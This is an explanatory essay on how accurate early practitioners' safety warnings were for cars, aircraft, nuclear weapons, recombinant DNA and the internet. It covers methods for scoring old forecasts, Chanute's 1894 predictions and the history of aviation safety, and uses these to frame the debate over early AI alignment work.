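# How accurate were early safety warnings about cars, aircraft, nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and the internet?

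## Five technologies and the people who worried about them early

An early safety warning is a statement, made before a technology is widely used, that it will cause a particular kind of harm. Builders and scientists made many such warnings about cars, aircraft, nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from different organisms) and the internet, some before a working version existed. All five technologies have now been around long enough to check how often these warnings were right.

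The accuracy of early safety warnings is relevant to artificial intelligence because people began working on AI's dangers long before they had capable systems to study. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, dates from 2000, more than twenty years before chatbots came into general use. It came to specialise in alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. People who think such early work can be useful and people who doubt it both appeal to history.

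Optimists tend to cite Leó Szilárd, the Hungarian physicist who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, and the molecular biologists who paused some of their experiments in 1974. In 2015 MIRI published studies by the researcher Katja Grace that checked whether the familiar stories of both cases were true. According to MIRI's *New report*, which announced the first study, Szilárd has a reputation as someone who foresaw a disruptive technology years ahead and successfully acted to reduce the risk.

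Some people doubt that early work on AI safety will succeed, and *Examples of early action on risks*, a page from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, sets out their reasoning. They argue that the danger from AI is unlike earlier ones and complicated to predict, and that most eminent scientists did not share the concern in the 2010s. The remedies have little use if the danger is not real, there is no feedback along the way on whether they are working, and the effort starts fifteen years or more before the event. Very few successful efforts have had all those features, so AI safety may not succeed either. But AI Impacts recognises that such efforts may be rare among the successes because people hardly ever make them. Pessimism is justified only if people have made such efforts and they tend to fail.

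### What counts as an early warning

More strictly, an early warning is a recorded statement that a technology will cause a specific harm, made before anyone could observe that harm at scale. The statement need not have been published, so Szilárd's secret patent counts. Because the harm must be specific, much general unease does not count. In 1927, for example, the bishop of Ripon suggested in a sermon to British scientists that physicists and chemists stop work for ten years, because the world was going too fast. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, a history of how people talked about atomic energy up to 1939, note that he said it tongue in cheek. Even if he had been serious, he would have been complaining about science rather than forecasting a specific harm.

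A practitioner is someone who was building, researching or professionally studying the technology when they spoke. Eminence in another field is not enough. A technology reaches maturity when it enters routine, large-scale use, though most maturity dates could reasonably be moved by five years or more. Lead time is the number of years from a warning to the harm, or to maturity if the harm never came.

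Practitioners also gave reassurances, which need checking as much as the warnings do. Ernest Rutherford, then the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting in 1933 that anyone who hoped to use atomic energy with the means then available was "talking moonshine". The first atomic bomb exploded twelve years later. Rutherford may not have said in public all that he thought. Badash and colleagues report that around 1930 he approached the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence to suggest that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence, but they cannot tell whether this was a real intuition or idle chatter.

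### The five technologies

Karl Benz patented his petrol-driven car in Germany in 1886. Cars remained a luxury for the rich until Henry Ford introduced the cheap Model T in 1908, and by the 1920s ordinary American households owned them. People were arguing about the safety of self-propelled road vehicles decades before Benz's patent. In 1831 a committee of the House of Commons took evidence on steam carriages, which a few engineers were then running on English roads, to find out whether the common fear of frequent accidents was justified. Every witness testified that the driver had perfect control, and the committee heard that a steam carriage, unlike a team of horses, could reverse its power when going downhill. The committee found the carriages "perfectly safe for passengers", according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament. The record for road vehicles therefore begins with reassurance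 from practitioners. But Quartz's *People have been worrying for more than a century* quotes an early complaint that the driver of a car no longer had the "intelligence of the horse in shaping his path".

Of the five technologies, aircraft have the longest written record of warnings. In 1670 Francesco Lana de Terzi, an Italian Jesuit, published a design for an airship that would hang from copper spheres with the air pumped out of them. It could not have flown, because copper thin enough to float would have collapsed under the pressure of the atmosphere, according to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City. But Lana de Terzi still counts as a practitioner, because he had measured the density of air and was studying the problem seriously. He said he had not built the airship because God would never allow an invention against which no city could be secure. People first went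 up in balloons in 1783, the Wright brothers flew a powered aeroplane in 1903, and airline travel became routine over the 1930s.

A nuclear weapon releases the energy inside atomic nuclei, most simply through a chain reaction in which each nucleus that splits emits neutrons that split others. Warnings began within a decade of the discovery of radioactivity in 1896. Frederick Soddy, a British chemist who had worked with Rutherford in Montreal, wrote in 1903 that the earth was "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" which perhaps lacked only a detonator. Badash and colleagues credit him with first drawing public attention to the danger. In lectures soon afterwards, he pointed out that the break-up of one radioactive atom does not set off the next. Thirty years later, Szilárd thought of a way it might. *Leo Szilard* (Bernstein, 1987) places Szilárd's idea five years before the discovery of fission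 and nine before the first self-sustaining reaction. The first bombs followed in 1945.

Recombinant DNA moved much faster. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer, to DNA from the common gut bacterium *E. coli*. The natural next step was to put the new molecule into living bacteria. Grace (2015) recounts in *The Asilomar Conference* that another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns, and that Berg discussed the hazards with colleagues and then gave up the experiment. In July 1974 a committee under Berg published a letter asking biologists everywhere to pause certain experiments. They did so until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 replaced the pause with safety rules. The first drug made with the technique, human insulin, went on sale in 1982.

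The internet grew out of ARPANET, a research network funded by the American military. Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* gives its size as four nodes at the end of 1969 and 37 by 1973. Businesses and the general public began using the internet in large numbers in the mid-1990s. Warnings about network security came before ARPANET's first node was connected. The engineer Paul Baran was designing a communications network that could survive an attack at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military. In *On Distributed Communications*, Baran (1964) assumed that spies would already be inside the network, so he aimed to make information too expensive to be worth stealing. Three years later, in *Remarks on the Question of Privacy*, he told a workshop on mental health records that computer systems would link up to save money and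 improve performance, and would at first lack safeguards to match the sensitivity of the information they held.

His RAND colleague Willis Ware presented the same view at a computing conference that April. Ware (1967), in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, assumed that people would try to break into shared computers and listed where they might get in: the files, the hardware, the software, the telephone lines, the staff, and "the ingenious user" who works out how the system is built and quietly changes it. He expected civilian systems to be harder to protect in one respect, because the customers of a commercial network may not answer to a common authority as soldiers do, and the private information that would tempt them was accumulating. The people who built ARPANET seem to have worried less. David Walden, who was on the team, recalled that if somebody at one of the sites had misbehaved,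 "somebody would have been fired".

| Technology | First shown to work | Maturity | Early practitioner statements | Years from statement to maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1886 (Benz) | 1920s, in the United States | 1831, on steam carriages, mainly reassurance | No useful figure |
| Aircraft | 1783 (balloon), 1903 (aeroplane) | 1930s | 1670 (Lana de Terzi) | About 260 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1945 (use in war) | 1903 (Soddy), 1934 (Szilárd's patent) | 42 and 11 |
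| Recombinant DNA | 1972 | 1982 (first drug on sale) | 1972 (Pollack), 1974 (Berg committee's letter) | About 10 and 8 |
| Internet | 1969 (ARPANET) | Mid-1990s | 1964 (Baran), 1967 (Ware) | About 30 |

The last column counts years to maturity rather than to harm, because the dates of the harms vary from one warning to the next. Nuclear weapons never came into everyday use, so the column uses 1945 as their date of maturity. Cars have no figure because steam carriages died out, and a count of ninety years from 1831 would treat two different machines as one.

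Lead times differ enormously, and a long one does not necessarily show foresight. Lana de Terzi warned about a craft that could not have flown. Soddy had no idea what the detonator might be. Eleven years before the first bomb, Szilárd had its principle but did not yet know which element would sustain the reaction. Baran and Ware showed more foresight, since they described a specific weakness in a specific kind of system about thirty years before most people had heard of it.

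The biologists' eight years are the time the first product took to reach the market, not a measure of how far ahead anyone was looking. The biologists were worried about experiments they could have done the following month, so MIRI classes the dangers behind the Asilomar conference as relatively immediate rather than long-term.

This affects which cases are relevant to the argument about AI. AI Impacts looks for a lead time of at least fifteen years, and the recombinant DNA letter's was far shorter. Szilárd's actual lead time was also too short, though AI Impacts thinks it quite plausible that he expected the bomb to take at least fifteen years.

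### Engineers' fears and everyone else's

Some of the best-remembered fears about these technologies came from people who had no part in developing them. When Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work in 1976, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned of an incurable disease or "even a monster", according to Gizmodo, and asked the city council for a two-year moratorium on the riskier research. Grace found that the biologists discussed less sensational risks: gut bacteria that might cause cancer or digest cellulose, drug-resistant microbes and plant diseases. Attributing Vellucci's warning to the biologists would make them seem more foolish than they were.

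*Radium in War*, a 1904 item in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, has a sub-heading about blowing up arsenals from a great distance. Further down, it reports a prediction by Pierre Curie, who had discovered radium with Marie Curie, that its great field would be medicine rather than warfare. Curie described his fears about radium in Stockholm the next year. In *Radioactive substances, especially radium*, Curie (1905) explained that carrying a few centigrams of a radium salt in a pocket for some hours has no effect at first, but after fifteen days causes redness and then a sore that is very hard to heal. Longer exposure could paralyse or kill. He also warned that radium could become very dangerous "in criminal hands" and compared it to Alfred Nobel's explosives, but concluded that mankind would still get more good than harm from new discoveries. Physicists had already seen the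 burns he described, whereas his warning about criminals was a vague conjecture.

Counting novelists' predictions causes the opposite error, because it can make the experts look wiser. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into *The World Set Free* in 1914, and people still cite the book as a prophecy. His bombs are small and go on burning indefinitely, which real ones do not. Wells took his physics from Soddy and dedicated the novel to one of Soddy's books, so counting it as a separate successful forecast would count Soddy twice. The novel in turn influenced scientists, since the Nuclear Museum traces Szilárd's fascination with atomic energy to reading Wells.

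Experts also disagreed with one another, so the divide was not simply between calm experts and a frightened public. Robert Millikan, the head of Caltech, was furious with Soddy for having "raised the hobgoblin" of atomic danger, and trusted that the creator had built the world foolproof. The MIT biologist Ethan Signer, as much a practitioner as Berg, warned on American television that recombinant DNA would lead to the "genetic engineering of people". Distillations describes Berg sitting next to him with his jaw clenched.

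Practitioners were not always the better judges, either. In 1831, ordinary people expected steam carriages to cause frequent accidents, while expert witnesses promised perfect control. Neither group had seen a road full of motor vehicles, but once such roads existed, accidents were frequent, as the public had feared.

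## How to score an old warning

Scoring the witnesses of 1831 as wrong requires a generous reading of their testimony, even though they look foolish now. They were talking about steam carriages, but the accidents came decades later with petrol cars. They also didn't say how many accidents would be too many, so the scorer has to decide. Anyone comparing warnings about five technologies has to make decisions like these in the same way each time.

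### Splitting a warning into parts

The first step is to find the exact words and their date, because people who retell a warning tend to make it more definite. The next is to ask whether the warning rested on known physics, an experiment, an analogy with an older technology, or experience of the thing in use. Pierre Curie's warning about radium burns rested on experience, while his warning about criminals was a guess. A guess may also come true, but that gives less reason to trust the next one.

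A warning usually has several parts, and some can be right while others are wrong. It names a kind of harm and may also give its size, its timing and the way society will respond. Each part gets one of five verdicts:

- Hit: the harm occurred in the form and roughly the size stated.
- False alarm: the harm did not occur, although nobody did anything that would have prevented it.
- Miss: a serious harm occurred that practitioners did not predict, or said would not happen.
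- Self-defeating: the warning led people to prevent the harm, and so looks false afterwards.
- Unresolved: the harm has not occurred but still could.

The overall verdict on a warning depends on whether it got the kind and size of the harm right. Errors about timing and response are recorded separately, because someone who foresaw a weapon but expected it twenty years later than it arrived was still right about the weapon.

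### Two measures of accuracy

One can ask how often practitioners were right when they gave a warning, or how often they had given a warning when a harm arrived. These need different denominators:

share of warnings that came true = hits / (hits + false alarms)

share of harms foreseen = hits / (hits + misses)

Self-defeating and unresolved warnings count as neither hits nor misses. A warning given by several people counts once. If one practitioner predicted a harm that another denied, and the harm occurred, the prediction counts as a hit and the denial as a miss.

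Someone who warns about everything will do well on the second measure and badly on the first. Experts can have the opposite problem. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last forecast period ended in 2022.

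Their figures give both measures if any probability above 50% counts as a warning. Warnings from specialists in nuclear proliferation came true 77% of the time (51 of 66), and these specialists had foreseen 74% of the changes that occurred (51 of 69). For the other forecasters, the shares were 55% and 41%. Specialists on borders were right in 76% of their warnings but had foreseen only 37% of the changes, so checking only the warnings would have made the two groups of specialists look equally good. The samples are small, though, and each person's answer about each country and period counts separately, so the proliferation specialists' 51 correct warnings concern just three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea.

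### Famous warnings, hindsight and vague words

Most people learn about old warnings from collections of famous ones, which distorts both measures. In an invented example, engineers gave twenty warnings about a machine. Eight came true, twelve were false alarms, and eight other harms arrived without warning. One writer collects the famous warnings that came true, and another collects famous mistakes, including confident claims that something could never happen.

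| Collection | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Warnings that came true | Harms foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 8 | 12 | 8 | 8/20 = 40% | 8/16 = 50% |
| Famous prophecies | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6/8 = 75% | 6/6 = 100% |
| Famous blunders | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2/8 = 25% | 2/8 = 25% |

The collector of prophecies gets a perfect score on harms foreseen, because a harm that nobody predicted has no prophecy to collect.

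Careful collections can have the same defect. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe most of the cases in the *Late lessons from early warnings* reports as ones where early warnings existed and no preventive action followed. These cases are good evidence that people ignore warnings, but they cannot show what share of warnings deserve attention, since the harm in them was real. A mistaken prediction can also stay well known even if only a minority of scientists believed it. Gavin (2025), in *But you said the ice was going to disappear in 10 years!*, recalls that some scientists predicted almost two decades ago that Arctic summer sea ice would soon vanish. The predictions never won wide acceptance among scientists, but Al Gore mentioned them, the press took them up, and people still bring them up.

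Even someone who ignored fame when choosing which warnings to score would still depend on surviving records. Szilárd's secret patent left a file, but a worry that an engineer mentioned over lunch probably left no record unless the engineer later became important enough for somebody to ask about it.

Hindsight also affects how people read the statements that survive. Readers who know about Hiroshima can easily see the atomic bomb in Soddy's storehouse with no known detonator. Vague wording makes this worse. The science fiction writer Robert Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner", and a cosmonaut orbited the Earth twelve years later. But *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) presented a scoring exercise that marked the prediction incorrect, and a reader objected. The prediction was correct if "space travel"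 means a person in orbit, but not if it means ordinary people buying tickets.

Hindsight can also make a judge too harsh. Gavin Leech, whose consultancy Arb Research did that scoring, often smirked at a claim from the 1950s, then realised it had come true under a different name.

Warnings of rare disasters are especially hard to score because history happens only once. In 1997 Tetlock's proliferation specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, against 18% for the other forecasters. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out in that period, the specialists would have scored worse. Twenty-five years without a nuclear war is weak evidence against someone who thought one fairly unlikely but possible. A warning that sets no deadline for a rare catastrophe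 therefore stays unresolved as long as the catastrophe could still happen.

### The year 2000 problem

Some warnings look false because people acted on them. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits to save memory, so in January 2000 they would have read the year as 1900. Programmers warned that billing, banking and power systems might fail. Companies and governments spent huge sums finding and correcting the faulty code, and there were few serious failures. Many people concluded that the experts had raised a false alarm.

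Little went wrong at New Year 2000 either because of the repairs or because the faults would have been a nuisance at worst. People who believe the second explanation point to countries such as Italy and Russia, which did much less and also escaped disaster. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because those countries depended less on old computer systems and ran a lot of foreign software that its makers had already fixed.

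The Y2K warning is easier to score in parts. Programs did misread the date when engineers tested them, so the warning about the kind of harm was self-defeating. Its timing was about as exact as it could be. Predictions that society would break down look more like false alarms, since even countries that prepared little came nowhere near it. Predictions that organisations would not act in time were wrong.

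The label "self-defeating" needs proof that people acted before the harm was due, and also a test, a near miss or an unprotected comparison group to show that the harm was on its way. Otherwise, anyone whose warning didn't come true could claim to have prevented the harm. Even with this evidence, leaving these warnings out of both measures has a drawback. If people had prevented four of the twelve harms that failed to appear in the invented example, the share of warnings that came true would be 8 of 16, or 50%, instead of 40%. Counting the four as successes would raise it to 12 of 20, or 60%. When many warnings are self-defeating, it is worth giving the share both ways.

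The year 2000 problem is also a poor guide to work begun decades ahead. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) rates historical cases from 0 to 10 by how closely they resemble early action on a severe, novel problem with little feedback. It gives the year 2000 problem 5.76 and Szilárd's case 7.24. AI Impacts also thinks that even people who started late could fix the year 2000 problem easily.

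### What reviews of old forecasts found

Researchers who have tried to score old forecasts in bulk have mostly found it hard. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy wanted to know how much to rely on forecasts of ten years or more, and Muehlhauser (2019) studied this question for it in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* He concluded that we can learn little of value from past forecasting exercises.

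Vague wording makes some old forecasts hard to check. A 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 gave no level of accuracy that would count as reliable. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check (the level was about 370). Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if data are missing. A 1980 forecast put the number of cities with more than a million people in 2000 at 400, but a later study could not find sources with figures for exactly that year.

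Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so their records are hard to judge: being right half the time is good if they claimed 50% confidence but bad if they claimed 90%. Forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, since Muehlhauser found no sign that the people who ran even the best-known exercises had ever checked their results. There is also usually no baseline, such as a forecast made by extending a trend, to show whether the questions were easy. Soddy had no data on past atomic explosions to extend in 1903. Economists do have past data, and Lunsford and West (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that simple statistical models gave reasonably well-calibrated forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead.

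When reviewers give a percentage, it depends heavily on the scoring rule. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) had ten senior US Army scientists judge 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. The average score was 76%, with partial credit for forecasts that were partly right. The figure rises to 81% if every forecast that was at least half right counts as a success, and to 89% if every forecast that pointed towards a still promising line of research counts.

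Kott and Perconti contrast their 76% success rate with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which found that only 14% of technology forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded. Fye's team counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened near the predicted year, so a twenty-year forecast could be off by at most six years either way. Kott and Perconti only had to decide whether the technology would exist by 2020. Some of the gap between 14% and 76% must come from that difference. Kott and Perconti had also discarded vague statements and removed caveats from the rest. They did not try to count technologies that arrived without a forecast, which they call perhaps a far more profound limitation. Their 76% is therefore comparable to the share of warnings that came true, but they have no figure comparable to the share of harms that were foreseen.

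The choice of judge matters at least as much. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, scored the same list at 7%. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that one group of graders found 30% of a set of his predictions true and 57% false, whereas Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 as correct. Luu thinks futurists get high scores by claiming credit for anything that vaguely resembles a prediction and counting only the successes. On a strict reading, he would also mark a prediction wrong if it came true for a different reason than its author gave.

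Karnofsky tried to avoid the problem of fame by choosing three writers known for their fiction rather than for being right: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb Research took predictions only from their non-fiction. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky considers this a respectable record for people who were mostly making casual guesses, but admits there is no clear benchmark. Luu graded a different set of futurists and thinks their record is poor. Judges differ even when they share a set of rules. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model rescore some of Asimov's predictions, and it agreed with Arb on seven of the ten it could match.

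### Chanute's forecasts of 1894

Octave Chanute, an American railway engineer, spent years collecting accounts of failed attempts to fly. He published them in 1894 as *Progress in Flying Machines*, nine years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, and stated his expectations in the conclusion. Seven of his statements make a useful test because he gave reasons for most of them and included some numbers.

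Octave Chanute called keeping a flying machine balanced the "most important and difficult" of the remaining problems, and safety the most important element of success. He reached this view because almost every practical failure in his book had come from a loss of equilibrium. He was right, and the Wrights owed their success largely to their work on control.

His predictions about war were more mixed. He argued that an airman could not drop explosives accurately, comparing it to shooting at a target from a moving train, but he thought the "promiscuous dropping of explosives from overhead" might add greatly to the horrors of battle. Bombers in the Second World War often missed their targets, and they killed enormous numbers of people. Guided bombs later made accuracy possible. He also expected aircraft to be very useful for reconnaissance, as they were from 1914.

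Chanute thought speeds might eventually reach 100 to 150 miles per hour. Airliners of the early 1930s flew at roughly that speed, but modern ones cruise at more than 500. He also expected that builders would seldom make machines for more than three to ten passengers. He reasoned that doubling every dimension of an aircraft increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so large machines should struggle to lift themselves. The geometry is correct, but lift also increases with the square of the speed, so a heavy aircraft can stay up by flying faster. Engines and materials also improved far more than he allowed for.

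Chanute was right that air freight would never be cheap. The inventor Hiram Maxim was using 300 horsepower to try to lift seven tons, about half of which was the machine itself. Chanute estimated that the same power could move 350 to 700 tons by rail or water, though more slowly. Air freight still costs several times as much as sea freight.

Finally, he was "glad to believe" that aircraft would make wars much rarer, a hope that Orville Wright later shared. He argued that a chance bomb might kill the commanders of the stronger army and that governments would not risk a war with so uncertain a result, but two world wars followed within fifty years.

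Under a lenient rule, a warning counts as accurate if its main claim held when air travel became routine in the 1930s and over the following decade. A strict rule requires every part of the warning to have held then and ever since.

| Chanute's statement | What it rested on | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance and safety are the hardest problem left | Experience of failed trials | Right | Right |
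| Dropped explosives will be inaccurate but add to the horrors of battle | Analogy with shooting from a train | Right | Wrong |
| Aircraft will serve for reconnaissance | No reason given | Right | Right |
| Speeds may reach 100 to 150 mph | Calculations of power and drag | Right | Wrong |
| Machines will seldom carry more than three to ten passengers | Geometry | Wrong | Wrong |
| Air freight will never be cheap | Comparison of engine power | Right | Right |
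| Wars will become much rarer | Argument about how governments behave | Wrong | Wrong |
| Total | | 5 of 7 (71%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |

The last two columns score the same statements by Chanute. The totals also depend on how his sentences are divided. If the inaccuracy of bombs and the horrors of battle count as two statements, the totals become 6 of 8 (75%) and 4 of 8 (50%).

Only two of the seven warn of harm, one saying that loss of balance would bring machines down and the other that explosives would make battle more horrible. Both came true, so his warnings were 100% accurate. But in a single passage he also gave two reassurances that proved wrong, that wars would become rare and that aircraft would probably not be efficient against ships and fortifications. If those count as harms he missed, he foresaw two of four, or 50%. Four cases are far too few for either percentage to be a good measure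 of his judgement.

His warning about explosives shows why the parts of a warning should be scored separately. He correctly predicted the kind of harm. He underestimated its size, because he thought aircraft could never carry a large quantity of explosives, and he gave no date. He was most wrong about the response, because he assumed that governments would see how terrible the weapon was and stop fighting.

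## Crashes: aircraft and cars

Like Chanute, most people who tried to fly in the 1890s put safety first. They worried about crashing, which was indeed their greatest danger, and several of the best-known experimenters died in their own machines. The people who promoted the first cars were far less worried, and they badly underestimated the danger of crashes. Many of them expected cars to make the roads safer, because a car has no horse to take fright and bolt.

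### Balance and the stall

A wing lifts because it moves through the air with its front edge tilted slightly upwards:

lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

The lift coefficient depends on the wing's shape and the angle at which it meets the air. On a typical wing, it rises with the angle up to about 15 degrees. Past that point the air stops following the upper surface and much of the lift disappears, which pilots call a stall. A stall doesn't depend on the engine, so gliders can stall too. The natural reaction to sinking is to pull the nose up, which makes the stall worse. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose and regain speed, which loses height.

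An aircraft can also tip over without stalling. Its lift acts at the centre of pressure and its weight at the centre of gravity, and unless the two points line up, the aircraft pitches up or down. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture to engineers in Chicago, Wilbur Wright (1901) explained that the centre of pressure moves with every change in the wind, so the two points never stay aligned for long. He compared an uncontrolled aircraft to a falling sheet of paper, which turns over as it drops. He said engineers already knew how to build adequate wings and engines, and that once they had solved balance and steering, "all other difficulties are of minor importance".

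Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, had made about two thousand glides by 1896, hanging from his glider and swinging his body to keep it balanced. That August a gust threw the nose up, the glider stalled, and he fell about 15 metres. He died the next day. Culick (2003), in *The Wright Brothers*, an engineering study of their work, argues that Lilienthal had rarely needed much control in his straight downhill glides, and that his method failed the first time he really needed it. Wilbur Wright was less certain about the cause. He thought weak construction might have killed both Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher, a British follower who crashed in 1899, but that flyers clearly needed better control either way.

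### How the Wrights worked on control

News of Lilienthal's death revived the Wrights' childhood interest in flight. They calculated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. Wilbur told the engineers that nobody would think it safe to ride a bicycle through a crowded street after five hours' practice, done ten seconds at a time. The brothers therefore planned to tether a glider in a steady wind and practise for hours close to the ground, but in their first season, at Kitty Hawk in 1900, they managed about two minutes of free gliding.

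The Wright brothers also rejected Lilienthal's method of control, which was to shift the pilot's weight. They explained in *The Early History of the Airplane* that the pilot's weight is limited, and so is the distance it can move, while the forces that upset the machine grow with the size of the wings and the strength of the wind. Movable surfaces do not have this limit, because the wind that disturbs the aircraft also acts on them. The brothers put a small horizontal surface, now called an elevator, in front of the wings to raise or lower the nose. To stop the machine rolling sideways, they twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and lifted more. Wilbur tried both ideas on a five-foot kite in August 1899, more than four years before the first powered flight.

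Most designers before the Wrights wanted an aircraft that would right itself, for example by having its wings set in a shallow V. The Wrights thought such a machine would keep rocking and be useful only in calm air, so they built one that did not right itself and relied on the pilot to keep it balanced.

The front elevator soon proved useful. During a glide in 1901, Wilbur Wright's glider climbed until it had almost stopped, as Lilienthal's had before his fatal crash. Wilbur turned the elevator fully and shifted his weight forward, and the glider sank to the ground nearly level.

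Other problems appeared only in flight. The brothers found that twisting the wings could turn the machine the wrong way, because the wing at the steeper angle also met more resistance and slowed down. They added a fixed vertical fin, which made the glider "absolutely dangerous", and then cured the fault by making the fin movable. In 1904 they found that their powered machine would sometimes tip over in a turn whatever the pilot did. A banked wing has to pull the aircraft round as well as hold it up:

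lift needed = weight ÷ cosine of the angle of bank

In a turn banked at 45 degrees, the wing must lift 41% more than the aircraft's weight, which raises its stalling speed by 19%. The Wrights had little speed to spare. They did not fully overcome the problem until September 1905, when they learned to lower the nose in a turn.

Culick points out that neither the Wrights nor their rivals wrote down equations for how an aircraft rotates, so they could not calculate whether a design would be stable. He thinks this probably explains why the Wrights put the elevator in front, which he regards as a mistake. Their early work on control was good enough for flight, but later designers mostly moved the elevator to the tail.

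### How dangerous flying became

By 1908 Wilbur was confident enough to write in *Scientific American* that flying as a sport would be safer than motor racing and "not much more dangerous than football" (reprinted in Smithsonian Education's *Flight's Future*). At least eighteen American football players had died in the 1905 season. Seven months after the article appeared, a propeller split while Orville was demonstrating an aircraft to the US Army. The crash killed his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, the first person to die in a powered aeroplane. About thirty flyers died in 1910, when the world had only a few hundred qualified pilots. Many thousands of people played football, so Wilbur's comparison was much too optimistic for the years that followed. He is partly excused by his condition of "a good machine", since many of those pilots were flying poor ones.

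Airlines later became very safe. On American scheduled airlines, nearly 30 passengers died for every 100 million passenger-miles in 1930, about 3 in 1940 and about 1 in 1950. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague calculated that one passenger died worldwide for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22, about a fortieth of the earlier risk.

Chanute and the Wrights were right about balance, and loss of control in flight is still one of the leading causes of death in airline accidents. In 2009 the crew of Air France flight 447 lost their airspeed readings over the Atlantic and held the nose up as the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing 228 people.

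But the other difficulties were not minor. Engineers knew about metal fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated loads, from railway axles long before the Wrights flew. It became a serious danger to passengers once airliners had pressurised cabins, which stretch slightly on every flight. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners in passenger service, broke up over the Mediterranean and killed 56 people. De Havilland, the manufacturer, had tested a section of cabin for fatigue, but its engineers had first put the same section under about twice the normal pressure, which made its metal more resistant to cracking than an ordinary Comet's. Investigators later put a whole aircraft in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin, which split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights.

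Crowded skies also led to mid-air collisions. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, in airspace where controllers did not keep aircraft apart, and all 128 people on board died. Better air traffic control made such collisions rare but did not end them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people.

Crews could also fail as a group. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM captain began his take-off without clearance while another jumbo jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft had left the runway but did not persist. The two aircraft collided, and 583 people died. Airlines later began to train junior crew to challenge captains, and captains to listen.

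The pioneers missed these dangers partly because they did not imagine airlines. Orville wrote in 1909 about pleasure trips and sightseeing. Wilbur said the same year that no airship would ever fly from New York to Paris, and that the flying machine would be "a special messenger, never a load-carrier". A few sportsmen flying open aircraft would not have faced the dangers that came with pressurised cabins, large crews and busy routes.

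### Did people build planes first and make them safe later?

Two well-known figures in the technology industry have used aviation to argue against worrying too early about AI. In February 2016 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, told the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* that talk of AI risk reminded him of someone in the 1800s worrying that planes might one day crash (publication date from WTKR's *Mark Zuckerberg ‘very concerned’ about ISIS threats*, 2016). He argued that people "developed planes first and then took care of flight safety", and that nobody would have built a plane if they had put safety first. Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg* also quotes him as saying in the interview that machines would serve humans "unless we really mess something up".

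Some people in the 1800s worried about crashes, and they helped to invent the aeroplane. The Wrights described two schools of experimenters. Hiram Maxim and the American scientist Samuel Langley concentrated on powered machines, while Lilienthal and Chanute worked on gliding and balance. Maxim gave up after spending $100,000, and Langley's full-size machine fell into the Potomac twice in late 1903. The Wrights sided with the second school because they thought it wasteful to put costly engines on wings that nobody knew how to manage. They made their first powered flight nine days after Langley's second failure.

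Zuckerberg could fairly reply that the Wrights needed control to fly at all, so their work does not show that anyone would put safety ahead of progress when the two conflict. The brothers gave up self-righting wings, the usual safety feature of the time, to get an aircraft that worked in wind. Wilbur told the Chicago engineers that anyone who wanted perfect safety "will do well to sit on a fence and watch the birds". And most of the protections airline passengers now rely on did come from studying accidents. The Comet inquiry changed how manufacturers test for fatigue, the Grand Canyon collision led Congress to create a new aviation agency, and the Tenerife crash changed how crews work together.

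Zuckerberg is mostly right about airline safety but wrong about the invention of the aeroplane. Early work on balance was necessary for safe flight, though it did not make flying safe on its own.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more careful argument in June 2023. He told reporters that worrying about the safety of human-level AI was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Turbojets "were not invented yet in 1930", he said (Fortune, 2023), and engineers eventually made them very reliable. He has also used 1920 as the date.

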